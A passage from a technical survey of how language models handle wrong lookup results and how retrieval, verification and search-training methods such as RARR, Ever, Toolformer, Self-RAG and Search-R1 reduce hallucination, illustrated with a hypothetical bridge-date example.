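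All nine models accepted more wrong answers from a user who wrote "my calculator showed" than from one who wrote "I believe the answer is", even though nothing confirmed that the user had a calculator.

A tilt of 2 is mild compared with those measured on arithmetic, which ranged from 7 to 36. For 1931 to remain the more probable answer after a tilt of 7 with w = 1, the model would have to start by assigning it about 1,100 times the probability of 1964. With w = 0.4, the ratio would have to be about 40 million. These figures overstate the effect because some of the tilt spreads to other answers, including the true one, but the model will still usually give a plainly stated result as its answer.

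This helps when the source is right. If the model favours 1934 and the source gives 1931, a low prior weight makes the model more likely to drop its mistake. The greatest danger is a source that repeats an error the model is already likely to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. If many web pages give the wrong year for the bridge, the model may have learned the error from them, and a search could then return one of those pages and seem to confirm it.

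Whether a source helps also depends on how well the model does alone. Earlier, s stood for the probability of a right answer after a lookup. It can be broken down as

s = r × P⁺ + (1 − r) × P⁻

where r is the probability that the source is right, P⁺ is the model's accuracy after a right result and P⁻ is its accuracy after a wrong one. In one group of problems, accuracy was 76.3% without outside help and 22.4% after a result that was wrong but close to the truth. Suppose a right result would have raised it to 95%. The source would then have to be right more than

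(0.763 − 0.224) / (0.95 − 0.224) ≈ 74%

of the time for a lookup to be worthwhile, before counting any delay. On problems that the models could almost never solve, even the wrong results helped, raising accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%.

The law also predicts that each successive result multiplies the weight of the model's original view by w, so at w = 0.4 that weight falls to 0.4³ = 0.064 after three results. In the tests with two results, the second counted more than the first, but when the two agreed, the second added less than the first had. An exact repeat added very little in most models. A model that runs many searches may therefore rely heavily on the last page it read.

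### Rejecting a result and using it anyway

A model could guard against wrong results by checking each one before using it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with propositional problems, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. When asked to judge proposed solutions that broke at least one condition, and given room to work through them, 11 of the 12 models rejected 90–100% and the other rejected 73%. But when the models had to solve the problem and the same proposals came from a tool or a user, they adopted 93–100% of the ones they had correctly rejected.

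The models judged proposals and solved problems in separate trials, so their rejections weren't in the context when they answered. They also had few alternatives to offer, since finding a solution is much harder than checking one. The smallest Ministral model solved only 2.6% of the problems unaided. The high rejection rates don't necessarily mean that the models were good judges, because every proposal in this check was invalid and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. However, when asked about individual conditions, most of the models could tell satisfied ones from broken ones better than chance.

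The pattern also appeared in physics and molecular biology problems, where ten of the 12 models wrote a median of 33 tokens or fewer out of the 4,096 they were allowed for reasoning. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted 93% of the wrong proposals when it had to answer briefly. With room to reason, it adopted 45% in the third of cases where it reasoned least and 21% in the third where it reasoned most, so interleaved thinking might help.

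A wrong fact from a search is often harder to catch than a broken condition. The year 1964 doesn't look wrong on its own, so the model has to recognize that the news item describes a reopening. In the biology problems, rejecting a proposal measurably reduced its use only on the task where checking was easiest, comparing two DNA strands position by position.

The researchers also found that a model can encode a sign that an answer is wrong without using it. In arithmetic, the last digit of a proposed answer can sometimes reveal an error. Linear probes on the activations of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B could detect whether that digit was consistent with the problem. Shifting the activations along the direction the probes identified changed Gemma's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's. Similarly, a model can encode the need for a tool without calling one. Software could run the check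 in a separate context and remove any result the model rejects before the model resumes its answer, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Evidence that doesn't reach the answer

Models can also have the right evidence in front of them and fail to use it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measures this by comparing a model's score in an ordinary setting, S, with its score with no evidence, S_none, and its score when it receives only the relevant passages, S_only:

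share recovered = (S − S_none) / (S_only − S_none)

Suppose two models both score 0.6 with search results and 0.9 with only the relevant passages. If the first scores 0.1 without evidence, search gives it 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, of the possible gain. If the second scores 0.5 without evidence, search gives it only 0.1/0.4, or 25%. This measure works only where the relevant passages improve on the score without evidence.

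Xia tested five open models. On synthetic questions, the models recovered less from the same evidence when it was part of a long input than when it came in compact form. But on two sets of questions that require several facts, they did better with the full input than with a retrieved selection from it.

These results are compatible with the high adoption rates that Kawada and Kellis found, because their experiments gave the model a short message that plainly stated one answer, while Xia's required it to find the evidence and turn it into an answer. A search result that states "The Velmar Bridge opened in 1931" is therefore much more likely to change the text than a long history of the region that mentions the opening in passing.

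### Checking a finished draft

Some methods avoid interrupting the model by letting it finish a draft, then checking and revising the whole text. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
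4. It writes a final version that takes the answers into account.

For example, a model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. The model answers "Chicago" when asked where Clinton was born, and it removes her from the final version. In tests on such lists, only about 17% of the names in a model's drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly.

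The method works better when the model answers the questions without its draft in context. In biographies written by a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, an automatic checker supported 55.9% of the facts in the drafts. That share rose to 60.8% when the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in context, and to 63.7% when it answered each question in a separate context. Adding an explicit comparison between each answer and the draft raised it to 71.4%. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, because models tend to agree with a claim stated in the question.

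Most of the improvement came from removing false claims. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Supported facts fell slightly, from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used no lookups, so their method can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned. A commercial system with search still did better on very rare facts. If the model has wrongly learned that the Velmar Bridge opened in 1934, it may give the same answer to the verification question and keep the error.

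The delay is also considerable. At 30 tokens per second, a 300-token draft takes 10 seconds, and the user has to wait for the draft, the questions and the answers before the final version begins. The separate questions can at least run in parallel.

### Revising a draft with search

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) added search to this kind of revision. A model reads the finished text and writes questions covering everything in it that needs support. For each question, the software retrieves five web pages and picks the most relevant passage of about four sentences. The model then decides whether the passage and the text imply the same answer to the question. If they disagree, it edits the text, changing as little as possible. The software rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the original text.

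The researchers scored both the support for the revised text and how much of the original it kept. Support was the share of sentences that human judges could fully attribute to the retrieved passages. One of the measures of preservation was

1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the original)

with a minimum of zero. Changing 1934 to 1931 in the two sentences about the Velmar Bridge alters one of 66 characters, so the score is about 0.98.

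On long answers to factual questions, RARR raised the share of supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the original intent in 90% of cases. An older editing system reached 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16%, often because it dropped sentences or condensed the passage into one. Manual editing did much better than either system. The researchers edited 30 passages by hand until every sentence had support, and the texts still scored 88% for preservation.

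Support from a source doesn't make a claim true. In one case, RARR changed the broadcaster of a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV because it found a page advertising reruns. The wording of a query can also lead the search to a source that supports a false claim. Searching for a sentence stating that California produces the most peaches returned an article supporting it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article naming South Carolina. FLARE runs the same risk when it uses its draft text as a query.

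RARR also left errors in place when one claim depended on another. It changed a statement that Homer Simpson has five fingers to say that he has four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. A statement of the Velmar Bridge's age in 1964 could stay wrong in the same way. Repairing a draft therefore requires checking how each correction affects the rest of the text.

A model repairing its text may also change too much. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) asked models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B had both. After the user withdrew B's priority, B was still the right choice because of its score, but models often struggled to keep answers that were still correct for another reason. Similarly, a model that changes the Velmar Bridge's opening year to 1931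 can keep a statement that the bridge is older than one built in 1950, because it is still true.

Later systems divide the text into smaller pieces or check it in more ways. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) introduces FIDES, which scored 0.64 on a combined measure of attribution in one test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.47 for RARR. *FactCorrector* (2026) splits a finished response into single claims, checks them with a separate critic and gives the model structured feedback for a rewrite. The paper also introduces VELI5, a dataset for testing and training models that correct long answers.

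*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines the four-step verification method with retrieval, because a model checking itself from memory may confirm its own errors. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that retrieval through a single channel can also be biased or incomplete, and combines outside evidence with several kinds of verification.

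### Checking each sentence before the next

*Ever* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) checks and repairs each sentence before the model writes the next one, so that an error has less chance to spread. The model picks out details such as dates, numbers and places, and writes a yes-or-no question about each. It then marks each detail as true, false or lacking enough evidence, using either its own knowledge or search results. The model corrects false details, and rewrites the whole sentence if a detail lacks enough evidence. It then checks the new version and, in long answers, adds the label "not sure" beside anything that still lacks support.

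They tested this on 183 biographies. The scores below are the percentages of facts that an automatic checker marked as supported, and the times are averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Seconds per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search or checking | 36.8 | 71.8 | – |
| Ever, checking from memory | 46.7 | 75.2 | 195.7 |
| RARR, after the draft | 37.8 | 74.3 | 210.5 |
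| Ever, checking with search | 76.9 | 94.5 | 141.8 |
| Search before writing | 79.4 | 92.7 | – |
| Search before writing, then Ever with search | 86.4 | 95.8 | 115.4 |

Searching before writing accounted for most of the possible improvement. With Llama 2 7B, it did better than using search to check each sentence afterwards. Doing both was best, and with that model the combination scored about five points higher than Self-RAG, which trains a model to judge whether its sources support what it writes.

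The large gap between Ever and RARR doesn't show how much the timing of the check matters. RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no support, while Ever rewrites them, which could explain much of the difference. Ever is more comparable to Dhuliawala and colleagues' four-step method, since both can run without search. With the same 65-billion-parameter Llama model, Ever scored 72.9 and the four-step method 71.4. But Kang and colleagues took the second figure from the original paper, which used a different automatic checker. The two papers list scores of 52.8 and 41.1 for the same InstructGPT model, so a gap of 1.5 points means little.

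The evidence on reasoning is similarly thin. On 500 HotpotQA questions, Ever answered 42.3% correctly and CRITIC 40.3%, a difference of ten questions. CRITIC corrects the reasoning as a whole after the model has finished it. These comparisons don't show that stopping errors early works better than a thorough revision at the end, though stopping them early makes sense given the research on hallucination snowballing.

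Checking one sentence at a time lets the reader start on the first sentence while the software checks the next. For a ten-sentence biography, Ever with search takes about 14 seconds per sentence, while RARR makes the reader wait three and a half minutes or read an unchecked draft. But someone reading 5 tokens per second finishes a 20-token sentence in about 4 seconds, and would still spend most of the time waiting for Ever. These timings are from 2023, and current systems may well be faster.

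A quick detector could reduce the wait by sending only doubtful claims to the slower search. *Grounding Probes* reports 53 to 81 milliseconds per text for a detector that labels individual tokens, and 60 to 198 milliseconds for a second model that reads the text and supplies activations to a probe. Methods that detect errors by sampling several answers take seconds. At the speeds reported in the paper, software could screen every sentence before showing it.

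## Training on examples of lookups

The triggers and repair methods above mostly put extra software around an existing model. A developer can instead train the model to request lookups itself. The simplest way is to have it imitate text in which a writer stops to check something, but such text is rare. An encyclopedia article might give 1931 as the year a bridge opened without recording that the author was unsure of the year and checked an archive.

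*From Final Artifacts to Trajectories* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a published text as a lossy compression of the search for evidence behind it. Literature reviews and legal judgments are plentiful, but records of how their authors searched are scarce, and paying experts to produce them is expensive.

Prompting is one way around the shortage. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives a model a few examples in which written reasoning alternates with actions such as searches, and the model continues the pattern. Developers have since trained models to follow this pattern without examples in the prompt.

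### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model write its own training examples. They used GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and ordinary web text:

1. A prompt with a few examples asks the model to add tool calls to a text. The software keeps the positions where the model gives the highest probability to starting a call.
2. The model writes several possible calls at each position, such as a question for a question-answering system.
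3. The software runs every call.
4. It keeps a call only if the result makes the next few words of the text easier to predict, by at least a set margin.
5. The model trains on the original text with the surviving calls and their results inserted.

Step 4 uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text:

L(z) = −Σ wⱼ log p(xⱼ | z, earlier text)

Here xⱼ is the j-th token after the call, and z is whatever the software places in front of the text. The weights wⱼ fall from 1/3 on the first token to 1/15 on the fifth, and are zero after that. The call survives if

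min(L(nothing), L(call without result)) − L(call with result) ≥ τ

Suppose the text reads "It opened in 1931 and carries two lanes", each word is one token, and a call just before the year asks when the Velmar Bridge opened. The year has a loss of 6.0 without the call, 5.4 with only the question, and 0.3 once the answer is added. If the next four words add 1.0 to the weighted total in each case, the totals are 3.0, 2.8 and 1.1. Adding the answer lowers the total by 2.8 − 1.1 = 1.7, so a filter with a margin of 1.0 keeps the call. If the same call came before "It", the year would be the fourth token and its weight would fall from 1/3 to 2/15. The reduction would then be only 5.1 × 2/15 = 0.68, and the filter would discard the call. The weighting therefore keeps calls close to the words they help predict.

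The filter also depends on what the model can already predict. If GPT-J could predict 1931 without the lookup, the answer could hardly lower the loss, and the filter would remove the call.

On T-REx, where the model completes a statement with a missing fact, Toolformer scored 53.5, compared with 31.9 for plain GPT-J and 39.8 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, Wikipedia search raised the score from 18.5 to 26.3, still below GPT-3's 29.0.

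In these tests, the software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. As a result, the model used a tool on 98.1% of the T-REx statements and on every WebQuestions item. When the marker had to be the single most likely token, those shares fell to 40.3% and 8.5%, and the scores fell to 47.8 and 19.3. Under this stricter rule, the model tended to skip the tool on statements it could complete more easily. It scored 44.3 on the T-REx statements it completed without a tool, compared with an average of 34.9 when tools were switched off. The training therefore taught some selectivity, but almost all of the gain on WebQuestions came from making the model call a tool nearly every time.

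Toolformer couldn't use one tool's output as another's input. A question about which club a footballer plays for now, for example, might need the calendar first and then a search. The training data contained no such chains because each tool's calls were sampled independently, and the tests allowed only one call per input. The model also couldn't rephrase a failed search, and it didn't account for how much computation a call would take. The method also needs a lot of text, as more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

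A more basic problem for checking claims is that the filter favors lookups that agree with the text, even when the text is wrong. Suppose a web page wrongly states that the bridge opened in 1934. A lookup that returns the correct year, 1931, makes "1934" harder to predict, so the filter discards it, but keeps a lookup that repeats the error. The surviving examples should therefore rarely include a result that contradicts the text, so the model gets little practice at correcting itself.

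An irrelevant result can also help prediction. In one of Schick and colleagues' examples, a search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a rock band's single. The passage was unrelated to the web page, but it lowered the loss by 0.92. The researchers suggest that a little of this noise may be useful, because the model learns from it not to follow every result blindly.

### Learning to judge support

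Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-RAG*, come closer to training a model in verification. Their model judges its sources and its own sentences with special tokens, which it generates like any others:

| Token type | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether to fetch passages | yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the request | relevant, irrelevant |
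| Support | Whether the passage backs the sentence | fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | How well the response serves the user | 1 to 5 |

GPT-4 supplied 4,000 to 20,000 labels of each type. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, called the critic, learned to reproduce them and agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most types. The critic then annotated 150,000 existing requests and answers. Wherever it predicted that retrieval would help with a sentence, the software inserted passages, and the critic labelled whether they were relevant and supported the sentence. The final model was trained on this annotated text, with the retrieved passages left out of the loss, and no longer needed the critic.

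When it answers, the model works one sentence at a time. If the probability of "yes" among the retrieve tokens passes a threshold, usually 0.2, the software fetches several passages and the model writes a candidate sentence from each. The software scores the candidates:

score = p(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Each of the last three terms is the share of probability the model gives to the best value of that type, such as "fully" for support. The software keeps the two best versions of the answer as it goes.

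Suppose one passage reports that the Velmar Bridge opened in 1931 and another reports that it reopened in 1964. The model writes "It opened in 1931" from the first and "It opened in 1964" from the second. If the two sentences are equally probable, their scores differ only in the other terms. The 1931 sentence might get 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2. The 1964 sentence might get 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4, because a report that the bridge reopened in 1964 doesn't support the claim that it opened that year.

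The most informative baseline is the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same requests and answers but without the special tokens or passages, and then given search results at test time.

| Test | Same data, ordinary retrieval | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (rare entities) | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA | 57.3 | 66.4 |
| PubHealth (checking health claims) | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 65.8 | 67.3 |
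| Biographies, factual accuracy | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| ASQA, correctness | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 7.5 | 67.8 |

Citation improved by far the most, and it is the skill the support token trains most directly. On ASQA's long answers, the model became much better at citing passages that backed its sentences, but no better at including the right answer.

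Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using 50,000 training examples. Training without the critic's tokens, or without retrieved passages, lowered accuracy a lot. Always using the top search result also lowered accuracy a lot on PopQA and ASQA. Removing the support score worsened results on ASQA, and raising its weight improved citation precision but made the text less fluent.

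The advantage may not carry over to other set-ups. *Retrieval as Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested Self-RAG with Llama 3 8B and a keyword search engine that returned three passages. Self-RAG averaged 28.0 across five sets of questions and three measures, while an ordinary model with one search averaged 30.8. Self-RAG did better on TriviaQA (50.2% exact matches against 46.4%) and worse on HotpotQA (19.6% against 26.1%). The researchers had to convert Self-RAG's answers to a standard form for scoring, which could account for some of the shortfall.

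Self-RAG's training data also contain no examples of corrections. The critic can mark a sentence as unsupported, but the answer then continues as before. The model learns to recognise unsupported sentences, and the software has to reject them by choosing other candidates.

### Lookups in the middle of a sentence

Some newer projects train models to look up a fact at the point in the visible text where it belongs. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this from the start of pretraining. They used GPT-4o to add database lookups to 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on these to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. In the bridge example, a lookup for the Velmar Bridge's opening year, followed by the result, would come between "It opened in" and "1931". The loss excludes the returned value,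 so training does little to make the model memorise it.

When writing biographies, a model with 382 million parameters trained with lookups scored 31.9 on FactScore, the percentage of facts that a trusted source supports. The same design trained without lookups scored 14.0, and Llama 2 7B, a far larger model, scored 34.0.

The model in *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) outputs a marker instead of a written query, and the software searches the database using the model's activations at that token. Forming a query this way took 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version that wrote out a question. A 360-million-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 33.3 on FactScore. Without lookups, the same design scored 1.3 and 11.9.

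An ordinary search before answering is still a strong alternative to learned lookups. With that search, the model trained without lookups beat Co-LMLM without it on TriviaQA (42.5 against 36.9) and T-REx (86.4 against 54.5), but lost on PopQA and SimpleQA. Co-LMLM with an initial search beat both of these setups on all four benchmarks, though only by a tenth of a point on T-REx.

Co-LMLM did not always look up facts when doing so would have helped. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before each short answer, the TriviaQA score rose from 36.9 to 43.3. On PopQA, the forced lookups corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong. The researchers also read 45 of the model's PopQA errors. In 32, the search returned the wrong fact. In 12, the model never looked up what the question asked for, and in one, it had the right fact but didn't use it. When asked who wrote the screenplay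 for the film *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. It seems to have followed the usual order of an encyclopedia entry instead of the question.

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) started from already trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 short training paragraphs from YAGO, a large database of facts, with a query before each fact. For a tenth of the queries, the researchers replaced the result with a failure marker so the models would learn to continue from their own knowledge. This lets the models keep writing when the database has no answer, but it also trains them to guess.

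The 8-billion-parameter model's PopQA score rose from 27.3 to 80.6. A model without lookup training scored 58.7 when given the entity's database entries in its context. On biographies, this approach did about as well as KARLA, scoring 58.2 to KARLA's 57.3. Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names in PopQA with exact Wikipedia titles, so everyday questions would be harder.

The researchers then swapped facts in the database, for instance giving Paris another city's population. The 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new value 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the untrained model with the new entries in its context. For the most popular entities, the figures were 95.6% and 77.8%. The untrained model sometimes reverted to the answer it had memorised. KARLA's design makes this less likely because the database value appears right where the model is about to state the fact.

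In all three projects, the lookup comes just before the fact. If the model has already written "1934", this training doesn't teach it to go back and check.

### Search traces

Other training examples include the lookups in the reasoning trace. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) hid one to four details, such as names and dates, in Wikipedia paragraphs and had the model recover them by searching. This avoids much of the data problem, because almost any factual paragraph can become an exercise with a known answer. A group of prompted models produced the first solutions, and the researchers kept only those that filled every gap correctly. Fine-tuned models then generated more, bringing the total to 10 million.

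Training on these traces before fine-tuning on HotpotQA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six sets of questions from 67.3 to 69.8. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved more, from 59.2 to 65.3.

Huang and colleagues instead work backwards from expert texts. Given a finished legal judgment, for example, a model infers the task, retrieves likely sources, and writes a plausible sequence of searching, comparing and drafting. The software actually runs the tools and discards sequences that score poorly on measures such as support from the sources. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same examples without the tool steps. Including the steps raised Qwen3-8B's score on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, from 52.5 to 56.2, but barely changed its score on ALCE, a test of answers with citations (87.9 to 88.0).

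These traces are tidier than real research. Huang and colleagues don't try to recover the original writers' false starts, and the searches come before the draft. The traces give a model examples of gathering evidence for a text, but not of questioning a sentence halfway through writing it.

A developer can also train a student model on traces from a stronger one. *SearchArt* (2026) collects several attempts at each question from large Qwen models and keeps those with a correct final answer. It drops any that have fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, or in which over 20% of tool calls failed. A correct answer doesn't show that every search was necessary, so the student may learn to make some pointless ones. *Traverse* (2026) keeps individual flawed turns in the context but excludes them from the loss, so the student can learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make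 it.

### What imitation doesn't teach

Fine-tuning on examples raises the probability of each token in them, which is a good way to teach a format. KARLA's models wrote almost no correct queries after seeing 100 examples of each relation, such as a place's population. With 1,000 examples, they named the right subject and relation about 87–91% of the time on YAGO. Examples also teach a model where to put a lookup, for instance just before a date.

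Training on a teacher model's lookups doesn't teach the student model to recognize which facts the student already knows. If the teacher knows that the Velmar Bridge opened in 1931, its example gives the year without a search. A student that doesn't know the year learns from this example to write one anyway. Self-RAG has a similar problem because it used GPT-4 to judge whether outside documents would improve an answer, without testing what the smaller model could answer alone.

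The same gap appears in judging evidence, where models learned the procedure without reliably getting better at the judgement. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trained models on traces that work through conflicting sources. It reports that the behaviour persisted when the prompt no longer described it, but that the share of responses reaching the right conclusion rose in only 7 of 12 configurations, which could easily be chance.

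One solution is to make the model's knowledge fit the examples. Zhao et al. and Feldman et al. exclude looked-up facts from the training loss, so the model mostly doesn't learn the facts it is trained to request. This requires control over pretraining, and the model knows very little without its database. Co-LMLM's score on SimpleQA fell from 21.7 to 0.5 when its database was disconnected.

The alternative is to make the examples fit the model, as Toolformer's filter partly does. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), the model being trained generates its own verification traces, but without using an outside source. Li and colleagues built their examples from Llama 3 8B's unaided answers. If the model answered a question correctly every time, the example contained only a direct answer. If its answer was partial or unclear, the example contained what the model knew, followed by a search request. For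 harder questions, the examples included follow-up queries, which GPT-4o-mini wrote.

After training on 40,000 such examples, the model averaged 40.7 on the five sets of questions, well above the 30.8 for a single search. But it still searched too much. It averaged almost exactly two searches per question on HotpotQA, PopQA and TriviaQA, compared with 0.77 on Natural Questions. The original model could answer 46.2% of the TriviaQA questions exactly right without searching, so on that dataset the trained model seems to have learned to follow a routine more than to judge whether each question needed a search. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers and correct decisions about when to search, cut its TriviaQA average from 1.99 searches to 1.25 and raised its overall score slightly, to 41.0.

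## Training lookups with reinforcement learning

A model trained by imitation learns to search where its examples do. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own complete attempts at a question, called rollouts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The developer needs questions with known answers and a working search engine, but no examples of good searches.

### Search-R1

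Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters this way. The prompt describes four kinds of text, each between its own pair of markers:

- reasoning, which the model must write first and again whenever it receives new information
- a search query, which it can write if it finds that it lacks some knowledge
- search results, which the software adds
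- the final answer, which should come "without detailed illustrations"

The prompt doesn't require the model to search or recommend a particular way of solving the problem. A rollout then runs in a loop:

1. The model generates tokens until it closes a query, closes an answer or ends its turn.
2. If it closed a query, the software runs the search, adds three Wikipedia passages between the result markers and returns to step 1.
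3. If it closed an answer, the rollout ends.
4. If it did neither, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and returns to step 1.

The rollout also ends if the model reaches a fixed limit on actions. In the bridge example, the model might reason that it isn't sure of the year, search for "Velmar Bridge opening year", read a passage that gives 1931, reason again and answer "1931".

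The outcome reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Searches earn nothing in themselves. The training algorithm turns the rewards into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each token. In GRPO, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of five rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.6/0.49 ≈ 1.22 and each incorrect one −0.4/0.49 ≈ −0.82. PPO, which Jin and colleagues used by default, instead estimates the advantages with a second model.

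A rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text from Wikipedia. Without any correction, training would also raise the probability of the Wikipedia passages after a right answer and lower it after a wrong one, although the model never has to write them. This could easily dominate. If a rollout has 150 tokens from the model and 900 from search results, 86% of the training signal would concern text the model didn't produce. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, which means giving each token a weight Iₜ of 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if the software retrieved it:

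objective = Σ Iₜ × (objective at token t) / Σ Iₜ

The retrieved text stays in the context, so the model can still learn to use it. Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1%, with gains on all seven test sets.

Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on those two and five other sets of short factual questions. These are the average percentages of exact matches:

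| Method | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| One search at the start | 30.4 | 27.0 |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (IRCoT) | 23.9 | 18.1 |
| Prompted to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning without search | 20.7 | 17.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Search-R1, starting from a raw model | 43.1 | 30.3 |
| Search-R1, starting from an instruction-tuned model | 38.5 | 32.5 |

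Models that searched during their reasoning without training for it did worse than models given one search at the start, so the training clearly taught them something about searching. But it also taught them to answer in the short form that exact matching requires. Even without search, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score by 9.5 points. The single-search baseline was not trained with reinforcement learning, so Search-R1's 12.7-point lead over it probably overstates the value of learning when and what to search. A model trained to answer after one initial search would be a fairer comparison, but it isn't among the baselines.

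The smaller raw model seems to have struggled mainly with the markers. A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), added a reward for following the format, and this model's average rose from 30.3% to 38.9%.

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design, in which generation pauses at each query and the retrieved documents don't count towards the loss.

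### Searches the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what appears in a rollout. If the model starts a search at a certain point with probability ε, the chance that at least one of G rollouts includes that search is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴳ

If a model searches at a given point with probability ε, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts searches there is 57% for ε = 0.1 but 0.8% for ε = 0.001. A model that almost never searches at some point will therefore almost never be rewarded for searching there, however useful the search would be.

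In the follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It rarely searched early in training, so it had few successful searches to learn from. With PPO it learned slowly and reached an average of 34.4%, compared with 43.4% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. With GRPO its training collapsed, and it scored 10.0%. They attribute the lack of early searches to the reasoning model being worse at following instructions, including those for calling the search engine. They attribute PPO's better result to its more stable updates. Current reasoning models have usually had some training with tools, so they may search more often from the start.

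The model also keeps searching only if the results help. When the search engine returned random passages, the model soon stopped using it. With an ordinary keyword engine, it searched increasingly often to make up for poor results and scored 35.2%. With the best engine, it made fewer, better-chosen searches and scored 43.0%.

Song and colleagues addressed the problem by rewarding the model directly for searching. In a first stage with 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not the answer was right. In the second stage, they dropped the search reward, scored the answer by its word overlap with the reference, and subtracted 2 for bad formatting.

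This produces rollouts that contain searches, but the first stage gives the same reward of 0.5 wherever the search occurs, so a model could get it by always searching at the start. To teach a model to stop and search after "It opened in", a developer would need rollouts with a search at that point, either because the model sometimes tries one there or because the software inserts it.

### Working out which search helped

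An outcome reward applies to the whole rollout. Suppose the model searches for "famous bridges", then for "Velmar Bridge opening year", and correctly answers 1931. GRPO gives both queries the same positive advantage. Over many rollouts, useful queries should appear more often in successful rollouts, but learning the difference this way is slow and noisy. If every rollout in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing even from an excellent query.

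In the Search-R1 follow-up, Jin and colleagues tested whether it helps to reward the model for finding a passage that contains the answer. They added 0.1 to the reward when the final answer was wrong but the retrieved text contained the right one. This lowered the average score in three of four comparisons and raised it by 0.3 points in the other. They suggest that the outcome reward already provides enough signal. However, the bonus, like the outcome reward, applied to the whole rollout, so it didn't single out the query that found the passage.

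Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, reward each query separately. They measure how much its results raise the model's probability of giving the right answer a*, compared with random results:

IGₜ = log p(a* | real results) − (1/N) × Σ log p(a* | random results j)

IG stands for information gain. The software averages each log probability over the tokens of the answer and uses N = 3 sets of random results, which come from searches on other questions. Only the tokens of the query get the extra reward:

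new advantage = A + α × IGₜ / (number of tokens in the query)

with α = 0.3. Suppose the log probability of "1931" is −0.2 after the search for the Velmar Bridge's opening year and averages −2.2 with random results. The information gain is 2.0, so each token in a six-token query gains 0.3 × 2.0/6 = 0.1. The search for "famous bridges" might have an information gain of only 0.1, which the system rounds down to zero.

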